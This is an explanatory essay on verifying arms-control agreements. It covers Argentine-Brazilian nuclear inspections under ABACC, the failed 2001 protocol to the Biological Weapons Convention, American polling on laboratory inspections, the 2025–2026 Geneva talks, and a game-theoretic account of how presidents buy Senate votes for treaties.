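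Brazil's own success with enrichment eased that worry. In September 1987, before announcing the achievement, Sarney sent an adviser, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín in person. Ricupero believed the news made it easier to win over reluctant Brazilians, because neither country was now ahead: "It is as if we had tied the game." The Soviet Union was still behind the United States when it refused the Baruch Plan.

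In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo revealed deep shafts at Cachimbo, an air force site in the Amazon region, and reported that they were for nuclear tests. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for radioactive waste. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international affairs for Argentina's nuclear commission, recalled that his colleagues doubted this because the site looked unsuitable for waste. But they saw no sign of an imminent test, and the Argentine government chose not to press the matter.

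### How the two countries inspect each other

Alfonsín and Sarney left office without setting up an inspection system. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, announced one in November 1990. The original plan was for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, without a new agency, according to a participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. The two countries exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material in January 1991 and began provisional inspections before signing a treaty.

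Argentina and Brazil signed a bilateral agreement on 18 July 1991 that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both congresses ratified it, and it took effect that December. In the same month, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which lets the IAEA inspect all nuclear material in both countries. The Quadripartite Agreement came into force in March 1994.

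Ornstein described the negotiations with the IAEA as extremely hard. The head of the Argentine delegation was in such a hurry that he annoyed the Brazilians and some of his own team. One Brazilian drew the IAEA's negotiator, Mohamed ElBaradei, as a camel with the Argentine on his back urging him on.

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how the system works. A commission of four, two from each country, supervises a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians. The two most senior officials, one from each country, swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the agency calls them in for particular missions instead of keeping them on permanent staff. In 2024 it used 55 of the 100 inspectors on its list.

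Each government reports what nuclear material it holds and every change in the amount. Before a visit, inspectors go to ABACC to learn about the plant and collect their instruments and metal seals. At the site they compare the reports with the operator's records, measure the material and take samples, usually alongside IAEA inspectors. They also check that the plant still matches its declared design. According to NTI, an American non-profit organisation, the rules allow a special inspection if they find a serious discrepancy.

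ABACC made 112 inspections in 2024, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check plant designs. Its inspectors were at Brazil's Angra 2 power station almost continuously from April to September while workers moved spent fuel into dry storage. The agency found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement.

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants doubted that anyone could recruit enough expert inspectors. ABACC avoids that problem by borrowing experts who already run similar plants in their own countries. But both governments might prefer lenient inspectors, since each is held to the same standard it applies to the other. Joint inspections with the IAEA reduce that risk, because the IAEA reaches its own conclusions.

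### Agreement among a few people

The presidents and small groups of diplomats around them made the main decisions. The diplomats worked out proposals that their presidents could accept and turned presidential visits into regular meetings. Technical staff from the nuclear commissions joined those meetings and arranged visits of their own. The two congresses took a formal role at the end, when they ratified the 1991 treaty.

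Brazil, at least, had no elite consensus at first. In September 1985 the government's leader in Congress and the president of the Senate both spoke in favour of an atomic bomb. A year earlier a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, had informally suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in its own government and had to withdraw the idea.

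Rex Nazareth, who headed Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney against letting Alfonsín see a Brazilian enrichment plant because he expected demands for still more openness. Castro Neves thought Nazareth was mostly protecting his own position. Castro Neves also said that the air force minister had proposed setting off a nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the day before civilians took over. The minister's document admitted that Brazil had no means of doing so, and Figueiredo called the proposal madness.

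Brazil's navy could have been the most dangerous opponent of inspection, but its leaders quickly agreed to open its Aramar plant. They wanted nuclear engines for submarines and argued against building weapons, so they gave up little by promising peaceful use. The American Joint Chiefs had accepted the 1963 test ban on similar terms, after the government promised that underground testing would continue.

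Voters had little direct part in these decisions. Menem and Collor won their elections in 1989 on promises to control inflation, and both saw nuclear policy largely as a question of money. Mallea and Spektor write that the presidential visits won public support, but that support came after the presidents had made their decisions. Voters probably had more influence indirectly. Public pressure helped push the military out of government in both countries, and nuclear officials feared that civilians would regard their programmes as an expensive whim of the generals. In 1988 Brazil's elected constitutional assembly limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. However, nearly all the witnesses in Rio were officials, who may have noticed less of what happened outside government.

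### Why they agreed

Cooperation began under the generals, who settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, so the return to civilian rule, the most familiar explanation, cannot account for its start. But only the civilian presidents who followed opened the enrichment plants. Both had domestic reasons to do so, because the visits helped them assert control over programmes that soldiers had run. Alfonsín could move faster because his armed forces had just lost a war and their former leaders were on trial. Sarney had to bargain with officers who had left power on their own terms.

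Nuclear Engineering International argues that the experts were important to the opening. The joint working group met every 120 days, and its members exchanged technical information and drafted proposals that Menem and Collor later adopted. Some of the personal ties were older, since the heads of the two nuclear commissions in the late 1970s already knew each other from the IAEA's board. These contacts would have made inspection less alarming, but they do not explain why the experts favoured restraint. Nicholas Wheeler, one of the historians in Rio, pointed out that scientists in India and Pakistan had pushed their governments towards the bomb. Nazareth was as much part of the nuclear establishment as anyone in the working group.

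Financial pressure explains some of the timing. By the late 1980s public finances in both countries were collapsing, and finance ministries complained that nuclear programmes used up funds and put off foreign investors. Menem and Collor, who wanted that investment, completed in about a year what their predecessors had discussed for five. The same shortage of money ruined much of the technical cooperation that was supposed to accompany inspection. Ornstein recalled that Argentine and Brazilian technicians met in border towns because nobody could pay for international travel.

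Foreign pressure drove enrichment into secrecy in the 1970s, but it also gave the two countries a reason to work together. Ornstein said that Argentina wanted to reassure the world without accepting full IAEA inspection, and that an agreement with Brazil was "the only possible way out". Brazil came to see the partnership as protection against the same demands. After the Cold War, governments that wanted better relations with Washington accepted the full inspection that the two countries had hoped to avoid. When Castro Neves told Canada's deputy foreign minister about this, she could hardly believe it. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

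These explanations are mostly compatible because they fit different years. Resentment of American policy brought the generals together, the civilian presidents opened the plants, and economic trouble and the end of the Cold War hurried the final agreement. This was all easier because neither side seriously expected a nuclear attack from the other. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, what the inspectors learned posed little danger to the country they inspected. Washington and Moscow never had that advantage, so the Argentine-Brazilian method may not work for rivals who fear each other more.

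### What Brazil would not show

The agreement did not give inspectors a right to see everything. Even during the friendly visits of the 1980s, hosts withheld some manufacturing details as industrial secrets. Such secrecy led to an international dispute in 2004, when Brazil was completing a much larger enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro.

IAEA inspectors found parts of the plant and its equipment covered. Brazilian officials said that their centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could copy them. Arms Control Today reported that the officials offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around it. Those measurements can show whether material is missing, but the IAEA also wanted to see more of the machinery to make sure that nobody could divert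 uranium inside the plant.

Critics suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design came from. Arms Control Today's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours of German or Pakistani technology, which Brazil's science minister denied, calling the technology "100 percent Brazilian". *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), in the journal *Science*, warned that the plant could be reconfigured to fuel several weapons a year and that any concession would set a precedent for Iran. Brazil's argument about trade secrets had some basis, since the American chemical industry had won protection for its own, but a country hiding a copied or illegal design would have made the same argument.

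In October 2004 Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not other components, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The IAEA accepted a compromise, and the centrifuge plant opened in May 2006.

Brazil has also refused the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and broader rights of access. Brazilian governments consider it intrusive and unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out new commitments of this kind until the nuclear powers made real progress on disarmament.

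Argentine officials disagreed about signing the protocol. Spektor reports that some thought signing would build confidence and encourage Brazil to follow, while others feared that it would make ABACC redundant and end Argentina's only view into the Brazilian programme. The two countries' joint refusal has had few commercial costs. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as a provisional substitute for the protocol for its members' sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

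A Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor profile with entries up to 2023 lists Brazil as having no Additional Protocol. The navy's submarine may force Brazil to decide whether to accept one, because inspectors cannot easily follow fuel aboard a vessel whose movements and reactor are military secrets. Brazil has been negotiating special procedures for that fuel with the IAEA and ABACC since 2022. The Rio Times reported that diplomats in Vienna doubted the IAEA would approve the procedures without something like an additional protocol. At the 2026 conference on the NPT, Brazil still called the Quadripartite Agreement "the relevant legal framework", and the fuel talks were continuing.

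## Inspecting biological research laboratories

Brazil could cover its centrifuges and still let inspectors measure the uranium going in and coming out, but inspectors have nothing comparable to measure in a biological laboratory. One vial of anthrax bacteria can grow into a large stock within weeks, so inspectors learn very little from a missing quantity. The fermenters that grow the bacteria can also make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors.

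### Why the 1972 convention has no inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, because a chemical ban would need verification that nobody could agree on. President Nixon made this easier in November 1969 by renouncing American biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter their use. A government that sees little military value in a weapon does not expect to lose much if another country cheats. The British draft would have let the UN investigate alleged attacks, but the text the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1971 left this out.

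The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Vaccine research needs dangerous germs, so the same flask can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intentions. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia requested an investigation of American-supported laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, and only China voted with it.

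The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Some people concluded that the convention needed inspectors, while others thought a determined cheat would get past any inspectors. The convention may still have done some good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from Geneva by the analyst Richard Guthrie, notes that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared and gives the convention a major part of the credit.

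### What the draft protocol would have required

From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would add legally binding checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete compromise text of about 200 pages. A new organisation, similar to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, would have run the checks.

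| Measure | What it would have involved |
| --- | --- |
| Declarations | Governments would list their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites that handled dangerous agents |
| Visits | Small teams would spend about two days at declared sites chosen at random, after about two weeks' notice |
| Clarification | The organisation could ask about gaps in a declaration and propose a visit to settle them |
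| Investigations | Larger teams would look into an alleged attack or a suspicious facility at short notice |

The visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, and the host would decide how much the visitors saw. The investigations were the counterpart of challenge inspections under the chemical treaty, but they would have been harder to start. A majority of the organisation's executive council would have had to approve an investigation of a suspicious facility, whereas a challenge inspection needs no such approval.

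### Drug companies, biodefence officials and allies

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the text and that no amendments would change this. The government's grounds, as Kull, Ramsay and colleagues (2004), in *Americans on WMD Proliferation*, summarise them, were that inspections could endanger American security and commercial interests "without providing reliable protection against cheaters". (Biodefence, which comes up throughout this argument, means research on protecting people from biological attack.)

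The main American drug manufacturers' association had opposed routine and random visits for years, although it would accept an investigation where there was serious suspicion. Its members' most valuable secrets were often living things, such as a microbe bred over years to make a drug efficiently, and a visitor could in principle carry off a few cells on a sleeve. Companies also feared that a visit by weapons inspectors would damage their reputations. The industry had some experience of such visits, because Russian teams went to Pfizer plants in the United States in 1994 under a separate arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States. One of those plants, in Indiana, interested the Russians because the US Army had built it in the Second World War to make anthrax bombs.

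Unlike chemical manufacturers, drug companies did not stand to lose exports if the United States stayed out, so they had no comparable commercial reason to support the protocol.

Biodefence officials worried instead that a list of a country's research sites and projects would reveal its weaknesses, because governments prepare for attacks by studying the agents their vaccines and detectors cannot stop. The United States also had projects it did not want to explain. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. Officials said both projects were defensive, but an outsider who came across either one would have had trouble telling.

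America's European allies wanted to finish the protocol, and about fifty countries had spoken in favour of doing so in the days before Mahley's statement. They mostly accepted that it was imperfect but thought that declarations and visits would be better than nothing, and several had agreed to weaker provisions to keep the United States in. Other governments, including Iran's, had their own objections, mainly about Western export controls. Because the United States refused, nobody found out whether these governments would have joined.

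The protocol never reached the Senate, so the two-thirds rule played no direct part in its failure. Party politics only partly explains the outcome. George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol, but the agencies had already argued for years under Clinton about how little access they could offer, even though he had publicly called for inspections. In 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would not revive the protocol. Presidents of both parties faced the same biodefence programme and drug companies, and in this case the elite consensus that mattered in Washington was mostly against inspection.

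### Would inspectors catch a cheat?

The United States objected that visits could expose secrets and that they were unlikely to uncover a hidden weapons programme. It is difficult to address both complaints together. A two-day visit in which the host controls what visitors see is unlikely to reveal either, while longer visits with more access would be more likely to reveal both. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Supporters of the protocol complained, fairly enough, that Washington had argued for several of the limits and then rejected the text as too weak.

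But the draft may really have been too weak. Amy Smithson, who had strongly supported the chemical treaty, assembled panels of scientists from industry and universities to examine it. In a report published two months before the United States rejected the draft, the panels concluded that the proposed teams were too small and their visits too short to assess a large site.

*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes a growing belief among specialists that real verification may be impossible because biotechnology is so thoroughly dual-use.

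Actual visits have been a little more encouraging. In January 1991 American and British specialists toured four Soviet institutes. Their hosts denied that the programme was offensive, but the visitors saw production capacity and explosive test chambers that made little sense for vaccine work, and they left convinced that it was. They had known where to look because a senior Soviet scientist, the kind of informant Melman had counted on in 1958, had defected in 1989.

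UN inspectors in Iraq had a harder time. They visited al-Hakam, the country's main biological weapons factory, in 1991, but Iraq told them it was a civilian plant, and they did not prove otherwise for nearly four years. Suppliers' records eventually exposed the programme by showing that Iraq had imported many tonnes more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents.

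Both sides can cite the Iraqi case. Inspectors uncovered a secret programme by finding an inconsistency that Iraq could not explain, but they had the right to go anywhere in a defeated country, and they needed years. A team on a two-day visit under the protocol would have had neither that access nor that much time, so the complaint that inspectors would not catch cheats was strong against the random visits. It was weaker against the investigations, which could have followed up a defector's story or a strange set of invoices.

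Supporters also argued that the protocol would make cheating harder, because a government would have to keep a secret programme out of declared laboratories, where it could most easily borrow staff and find a legitimate cover. The small factory in Nevada weakens this argument, since it suggests that a separate site would not cost much. American officials also worried that a clean report would make a cheat look innocent, but intelligence agencies were unlikely to stop watching a suspect just because inspectors had found nothing.

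The host's control over access should have been enough to protect most companies' secrets, since their plants already admitted government drug inspectors, including foreign ones. It would have given biodefence secrets less protection, because a declaration could reveal some of them before any inspector arrived.

### What Americans thought in 2004

Less than three years after the rejection, Kull's group at the University of Maryland asked the public about inspecting laboratories. From 16 to 22 March 2004, it surveyed 1,311 adults from a panel that the polling firm Knowledge Networks had recruited at random from households with telephones. The firm gave internet access to households that lacked it. The researchers put many of the questions to only part of the sample so that they could test different versions. The margin of error ranged from 2.8 percentage points for questions put to the whole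 sample to 4.5 for those put to two-fifths of it.

One group of respondents read that people disagreed about whether international inspectors should have the right to enter biological research laboratories in every country, including the United States, to check for weapons work. Of this group, 92 per cent said inspectors should have that right and 7 per cent said they should not.

Another two-fifths of the sample, about 520 people, first read an argument on each side. The case against was that inspectors might pick up information useful to their own countries in commercial biotechnology and biodefence. The case in favour was that Iran, North Korea, Russia and China had signed the treaty, so it would be important for American security to be able to inspect their laboratories. After reading both, 76 per cent favoured inspections and 20 per cent opposed them. (Kull's article for the Arms Control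 Association gives 22 per cent opposed, but the report and the questionnaire both have 20.)

The drop from 92 to 76 may not be due only to hearing the arguments, because the wording also changed. In the questionnaire, PIPA's *Americans on WMD Proliferation* (2004), the first group considered whether inspectors should have a "right to examine" laboratories, while the second considered inspections of "certain" laboratories. Either change might have affected some answers. The direction of any effect isn't obvious, because inspecting only certain laboratories sounds less intrusive.

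The bigger problem is that the poll left out one of the government's arguments. The government had said that inspections would expose secrets and would fail to catch cheats, but respondents read only about the secrets. In the argument for inspections, they read that inspectors would "seek to make sure" that hostile countries were not developing weapons, but not that inspectors might search a laboratory in one of those countries and find nothing. This omission probably raised support, particularly among Republicans, whom Kull found to be more easily swayed by arguments that international arrangements don't work, but we don't know by how much. In the same survey, most people accepted that a nuclear test ban would do little to stop proliferation and still wanted to join it.

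Two other survey questions about inspection provide a comparison for the 92 per cent figure. Both concerned Pakistan, where scientists had been selling nuclear technology abroad.

| What respondents considered | For inspection (%) | Against (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right to examine biological laboratories everywhere, with no arguments given | 92 | 7 |
| Inspection of certain biological laboratories, after one argument on each side | 76 | 20 |
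| Stronger international inspections, or more reliance on threats of force | 73 | 23 |
| Pressing Pakistan to admit inspectors, at some risk to the hunt for al-Qaeda | 64 | 32 |

These questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but support was highest when the question included no drawback or alternative to inspection. When people had to weigh inspection against something else, between about two-thirds and three-quarters chose it. That is a large majority and probably a better guide to public opinion than 92 per cent.

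### The mistaken belief about government policy

The researchers then asked the group that had seen no arguments whether the United States favoured or opposed such inspections. Only 23 per cent knew that it was opposed, while 74 per cent thought it was in favour.

Because only 23 per cent of those asked knew that the government opposed inspections, a president could have felt only limited pressure over the policy. Only people who wanted inspections and knew of the government's opposition had a reason to complain. With 92 per cent in favour of inspections, that group must have been between 15 and 23 per cent of those asked. Support was well above the 70 per cent that Graham thought enough to make the American system respond, but far fewer than 70 per cent could have held the government responsible, and presumably only a few of them cared enough to do so.

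Part of the error may be wishful thinking. Respondents were asked about the government's view just after giving their own, and people often assume that sensible authorities agree with them. But two-thirds of those asked about nuclear weapons recognised that the Bush administration did not share the goal of eliminating them. The biological protocol was much less well known. In yet another part of the sample, 40 per cent did not think any treaty banning biological weapons existed.

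Kull thought better information would probably have made some difference, because people cared about the spread of these weapons. But he doubted that the public would ever follow the details of arms control, and he accepted that some people who learned of the disagreement might defer to officials instead of objecting. If so, correcting the mistake would have angered some voters and persuaded others to accept the government's position. The poll doesn't show how many would have reacted each way, because the researchers did not tell respondents the truth and ask again.

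### What the specialists thought

Smithson asked a similar question of people much closer to the decision. The respondents were current and former officials, members of Congress and congressional staff, and outside experts with influence on policy. Smithson asked them whether governments should begin negotiations to design on-site inspections and other ways of monitoring the convention. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, 21 per cent said no and 10 per cent had no opinion. Smithson presented the results at the Carnegie Endowment in 2006.

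These figures look similar to the public's 76 and 20 per cent. However, only 52 of the 344 people Smithson invited took part, so 69 per cent is 36 people, and those who answer a survey on biological weapons are more likely than their colleagues to want something done about these weapons. Agreeing to open negotiations is also easier than agreeing to admit inspectors, since a negotiator could still refuse inspections later.

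Even with those reservations, the survey suggests that not everyone who understood the subject rejected inspection. Respondents on both sides of the question commented that nothing would happen without American leadership. Respondents thought the most useful measures were compulsory safety and security rules for laboratories that handle highly infectious germs. Ninety-eight per cent supported rigorous biosecurity, meaning precautions against theft and misuse of germs. Sixty-five per cent supported international safety standards, but only 21 per cent thought it would help for each country to write its own rules. Several added that governments lacked the will to carry out most of the policies these respondents had just endorsed. Only four people rated the government's performance as very good, and three of them were senior officials at the time.

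### An American proposal without a text

The US government began to soften its tone under President Biden. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021) called for new measures to increase transparency and compliance and urged delegations to give up "old all-or-nothing mindsets". In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on seven topics, one of which was compliance and verification. This was the first time in 21 years that they had agreed to put verification on the agenda.

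On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state. Fluegel thought nobody in the field expected AI to solve the verification problem by itself, but advised diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and offer Trump a chance to export American technology.

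The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical essay by a veteran observer of the Geneva meetings, found no plan behind Trump's announcement. Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a paper explaining the idea. According to a rumour in Geneva, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pressed for the passage late in the drafting, which would explain why Trump linked the idea to risky experiments and the COVID-19 pandemic.

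The administration did send an under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, to Geneva that December. According to the flyer for his lunchtime event, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the discussion would cover what AI is and how it could help. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in the voluntary reports they exchange each year, flag worrying research, trace the source of an outbreak and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not mention verification until the last paragraph of his remarks, and he did not connect it with AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would test such a system or keep it trustworthy, the speakers avoided the question.

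Most of these uses would be worthwhile. Software that flags unusual purchases might have found Iraq's growth medium sooner. But none of them would give foreign inspectors the right to enter a laboratory, and if software flagged a purchase, governments would still need someone to go and ask about it, as the UN did after it had the Iraqi invoices. The announcement is better evidence that an American president now sees some advantage in using the word "verification" than that the United States has accepted inspection.

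### Stricter rules for American laboratories

The Trump administration has been more definite about research at home. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. It replaced a 2024 policy, according to a web page of the same title (2026) from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

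Scientists must state in writing whether a proposed project falls, or might fall, under the ban. An independent body will review the borderline projects, and each year it may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk. Researchers who unintentionally begin forbidden work must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. Universities and institutes that take federal money must also report dangerous work that others pay for, and the government will treat those reports as confidential business information where appropriate.

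This policy shares some features with the 2001 protocol, including declarations, random checks and protection for trade secrets. But the people checking are American and mostly read documents. Laboratories that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. Any inspector would also need considerable judgement, because an experiment is forbidden only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", which nobody can determine by looking at the equipment. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

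Public opinion already favoured such restrictions in 2004, when 68 per cent of Kull's respondents opposed inventing new infectious diseases for biodefence research, even after reading that terrorists might do the same, and 28 per cent supported it.

The policy influences research abroad through American funding. American agencies may pay for risky research in a foreign laboratory only after assessing whether it is properly supervised, and they may not pay for any in "countries of concern". The laboratories that worry Washington most will therefore not receive the scrutiny that comes with American funds. The administration relies on persuasion to influence those laboratories. HHS's *Joint Statement High Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 28 July, encourages other countries to end the research and adopt strong safety standards.

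### The talks in Geneva, 2025–2026

The working group was supposed to finish its report in December 2025 but did not. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, called delegates back for February. The annual meeting of the convention's members, which was to act on the report, lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

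The draft report proposes another working group, open to all members, to develop ways of checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. It would not create an inspectorate. Even this has been difficult to agree on, because any delegation can block the result. At the August 2026 session the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", less than a year after Trump had promised to lead on enforcement. Russia and Iran objected most persistently over the year. Delegates also argued about sanctions, export controls and whether the European Union could contribute to a fund.

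By the end of that week, a small group led by the Netherlands had settled almost all the remaining wording on what the verification talks might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the whole text, either formally or in side meetings. That figure overstates their progress, since any government may withdraw its agreement to individual parts if there is no deal on the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

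The group's tenth session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, is the last before its mandate runs out. Its report goes to a review conference in 2027. Meyer wants decisions that the conference can put into effect at once, because the one after that is not due until 2032.

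## Buying Senate votes: SALT II and New START

Presidents often have to give senators something in return for approving an arms control treaty. Clinton agreed in 1997 to reorganise the foreign policy agencies, as Helms had long demanded. Two other Democratic presidents offered military spending. In 1979 Jimmy Carter promised a bigger defence budget to win votes for SALT II, the treaty from the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union, but he gave up before the Senate voted. In 2010 Barack Obama promised about $85 billion to modernise nuclear weapons, and the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26.

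Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), argue that presidents known as doves must make larger concessions at home than presidents known as hawks to get the same kind of treaty ratified. Their theory implies that a dove could also have opened relations with communist China, but only with larger concessions at home. People often say that only a hawk like Nixon could have done it.

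### Why senators doubt a dove

The model has three main actors. The president negotiates the treaty and knows whether the other country will keep it. The pivotal senator, whose vote decides whether the treaty gets the two-thirds majority it needs, doesn't know this. The endorser is a senator who specialises in defence, knows as much as the president, and is usually more hawkish than other senators.

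All three want military strength, but they also want to spend money on other things. If $m_D$ is the share of national resources that the United States devotes to its military, and $m_F$ is the share that its rival devotes, each person's utility is

$U = (1 - m_D) + g\,\dfrac{m_D}{m_D + m_F}$

The first term is what remains for civilian use. The fraction is America's share of whatever the two countries compete over, and this share depends on their relative military effort. The weight $g$ measures hawkishness, meaning how much a person values that share compared with civilian spending.

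Setting the derivative to zero gives each person's preferred military effort, $\sqrt{g\,m_F} - m_F$. Suppose both countries now spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.15.

| | Dove (g = 0.6) | Hawk (g = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred American effort if the rival spends 0.2 | about 0.15 | about 0.25 |
| Change in utility if both countries comply | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| Change in utility if the rival stays at 0.2 | +0.007 | −0.021 |

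The hawk and the dove both gain if the rival complies, because each country saves money and the balance between them stays the same. If the rival cheats, the hawk loses, but the dove still gains slightly because the dove wanted to cut to about 0.15 anyway. When a hawkish president signs this treaty, a senator can therefore infer that the president expects the rival to comply. A dove would sign either way, so the senator learns nothing about the rival from a dove's signature, even if the dove is honest.

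A senator with $g = 1$ and no other motive should still support this treaty if the chance of compliance is above 30 per cent. Kreps and colleagues then add a partisan motive, a benefit that some senators get from denying the president a victory. A benefit of 0.02 raises the required chance of compliance to 58 per cent. A senator with no partisan motive would have the same threshold if $g$ were about 1.7. An observer therefore could not tell from the vote alone whether a senator distrusted the Russians or wanted to deny the president a victory.

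### What a paid endorsement is worth

A dovish president can reassure the pivotal senator by getting the endorser to vouch for the treaty. Kreps and colleagues argue that this endorsement is informative even when the president gives something in return for it, because an endorser who knows that the rival will cheat demands more.

Suppose an endorser with $g = 1$ would gain 0.06 from seeing the president defeated. If the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 0.05 to the endorser, who needs a payment of only 0.01 to support it. If the rival will cheat, the endorser would lose 0.021 from the treaty as well as forgoing the 0.06, so the required payment rises to about 0.08. The other senators can see what the president paid, and they can conclude from a low payment that the treaty is safe.

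The president also has reason to make an offer to the endorser, who already knows whether the treaty is safe or dangerous. The pivotal senator can't tell, so an offer made directly to that senator would have to be too generous for a president with a dangerous treaty to match.

In the example, polarisation that raises the benefit of defeating the president from 0.06 to 0.08 triples the endorser's price for the same safe treaty, from 0.01 to 0.03. A wider policy gap between the parties also raises the price, because it makes more presidents look like doves to the pivotal senator. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to respond by accepting smaller arms cuts, refusing to pay and risking defeat, or making executive agreements that avoid the two-thirds vote.

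However, the other senators can learn about the treaty from the endorser's demands only if they know roughly what the endorser would demand for a safe treaty. In a polarised Senate they may not know this, because an endorser who demands a great deal could either know something alarming about the Russians or simply want the president to lose.

The payment for an endorsement is usually military spending on something the treaty does not cover. A new bridge in the endorser's state would look bad and undermine the claim that the treaty is safe. In 1972, the Joint Chiefs asked for new submarines and bombers in return for supporting Nixon's accords with Moscow. Nixon gave up little by agreeing. His adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway".

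### Public support for SALT II

Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty set equal limits on the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers. Each side would monitor the other with satellites and other remote sensors, so there were no inspectors.

Platt (1982) reports in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* that 67 to 80 per cent of Americans in Harris polls between 1977 and 1979 favoured a new agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear arms. But the public knew very little about SALT II. In January 1979 a substantial majority could not say which countries were negotiating it.

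Support for the actual treaty fell quickly. Platt gives figures from NBC News and the Associated Press:

| 1979 | Favour SALT II (%) | Oppose (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 72 | 19 |
| July | 50 | 40 |
| September | 43 | 50 |

Graham, who collected 112 surveys with questions on SALT II or strategic arms control, says support for the treaty itself never rose much above 40 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the 72 per cent in April, unless many respondents were still answering as if the question were about arms control in general. In both accounts, support fell during 1979. Meanwhile, about 70 per cent of Americans continued to favour arms control talks.

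Carter's officials had argued about this difference. Pat Caddell, the president's pollster, thought people who supported the talks would support the treaty. Opinion analysts at the State Department warned that they might not, and Graham, who worked at the government's arms control agency at the time, concludes that the analysts were right. He also thought the administration promoted the treaty badly. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to destroy several hundred missiles and the United States to destroy none, but officials left this until the last paragraphs of their speeches because strategists considered it unimportant.

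### Doubts about monitoring

John Glenn, a Democratic senator, saw verification as the main issue. In November 1977 he asked the administration for a simple chart showing how well the United States could monitor each weapon in the treaty. The chart took about eight months to arrive. A middle-ranking official delivered it, describing it as the work of a low-level group, so that government experts who disagreed with parts of it could disown it later. Platt thinks the episode strengthened Glenn's doubts, since a senator who cannot see the intelligence has to rely partly on the judgement of those who can.

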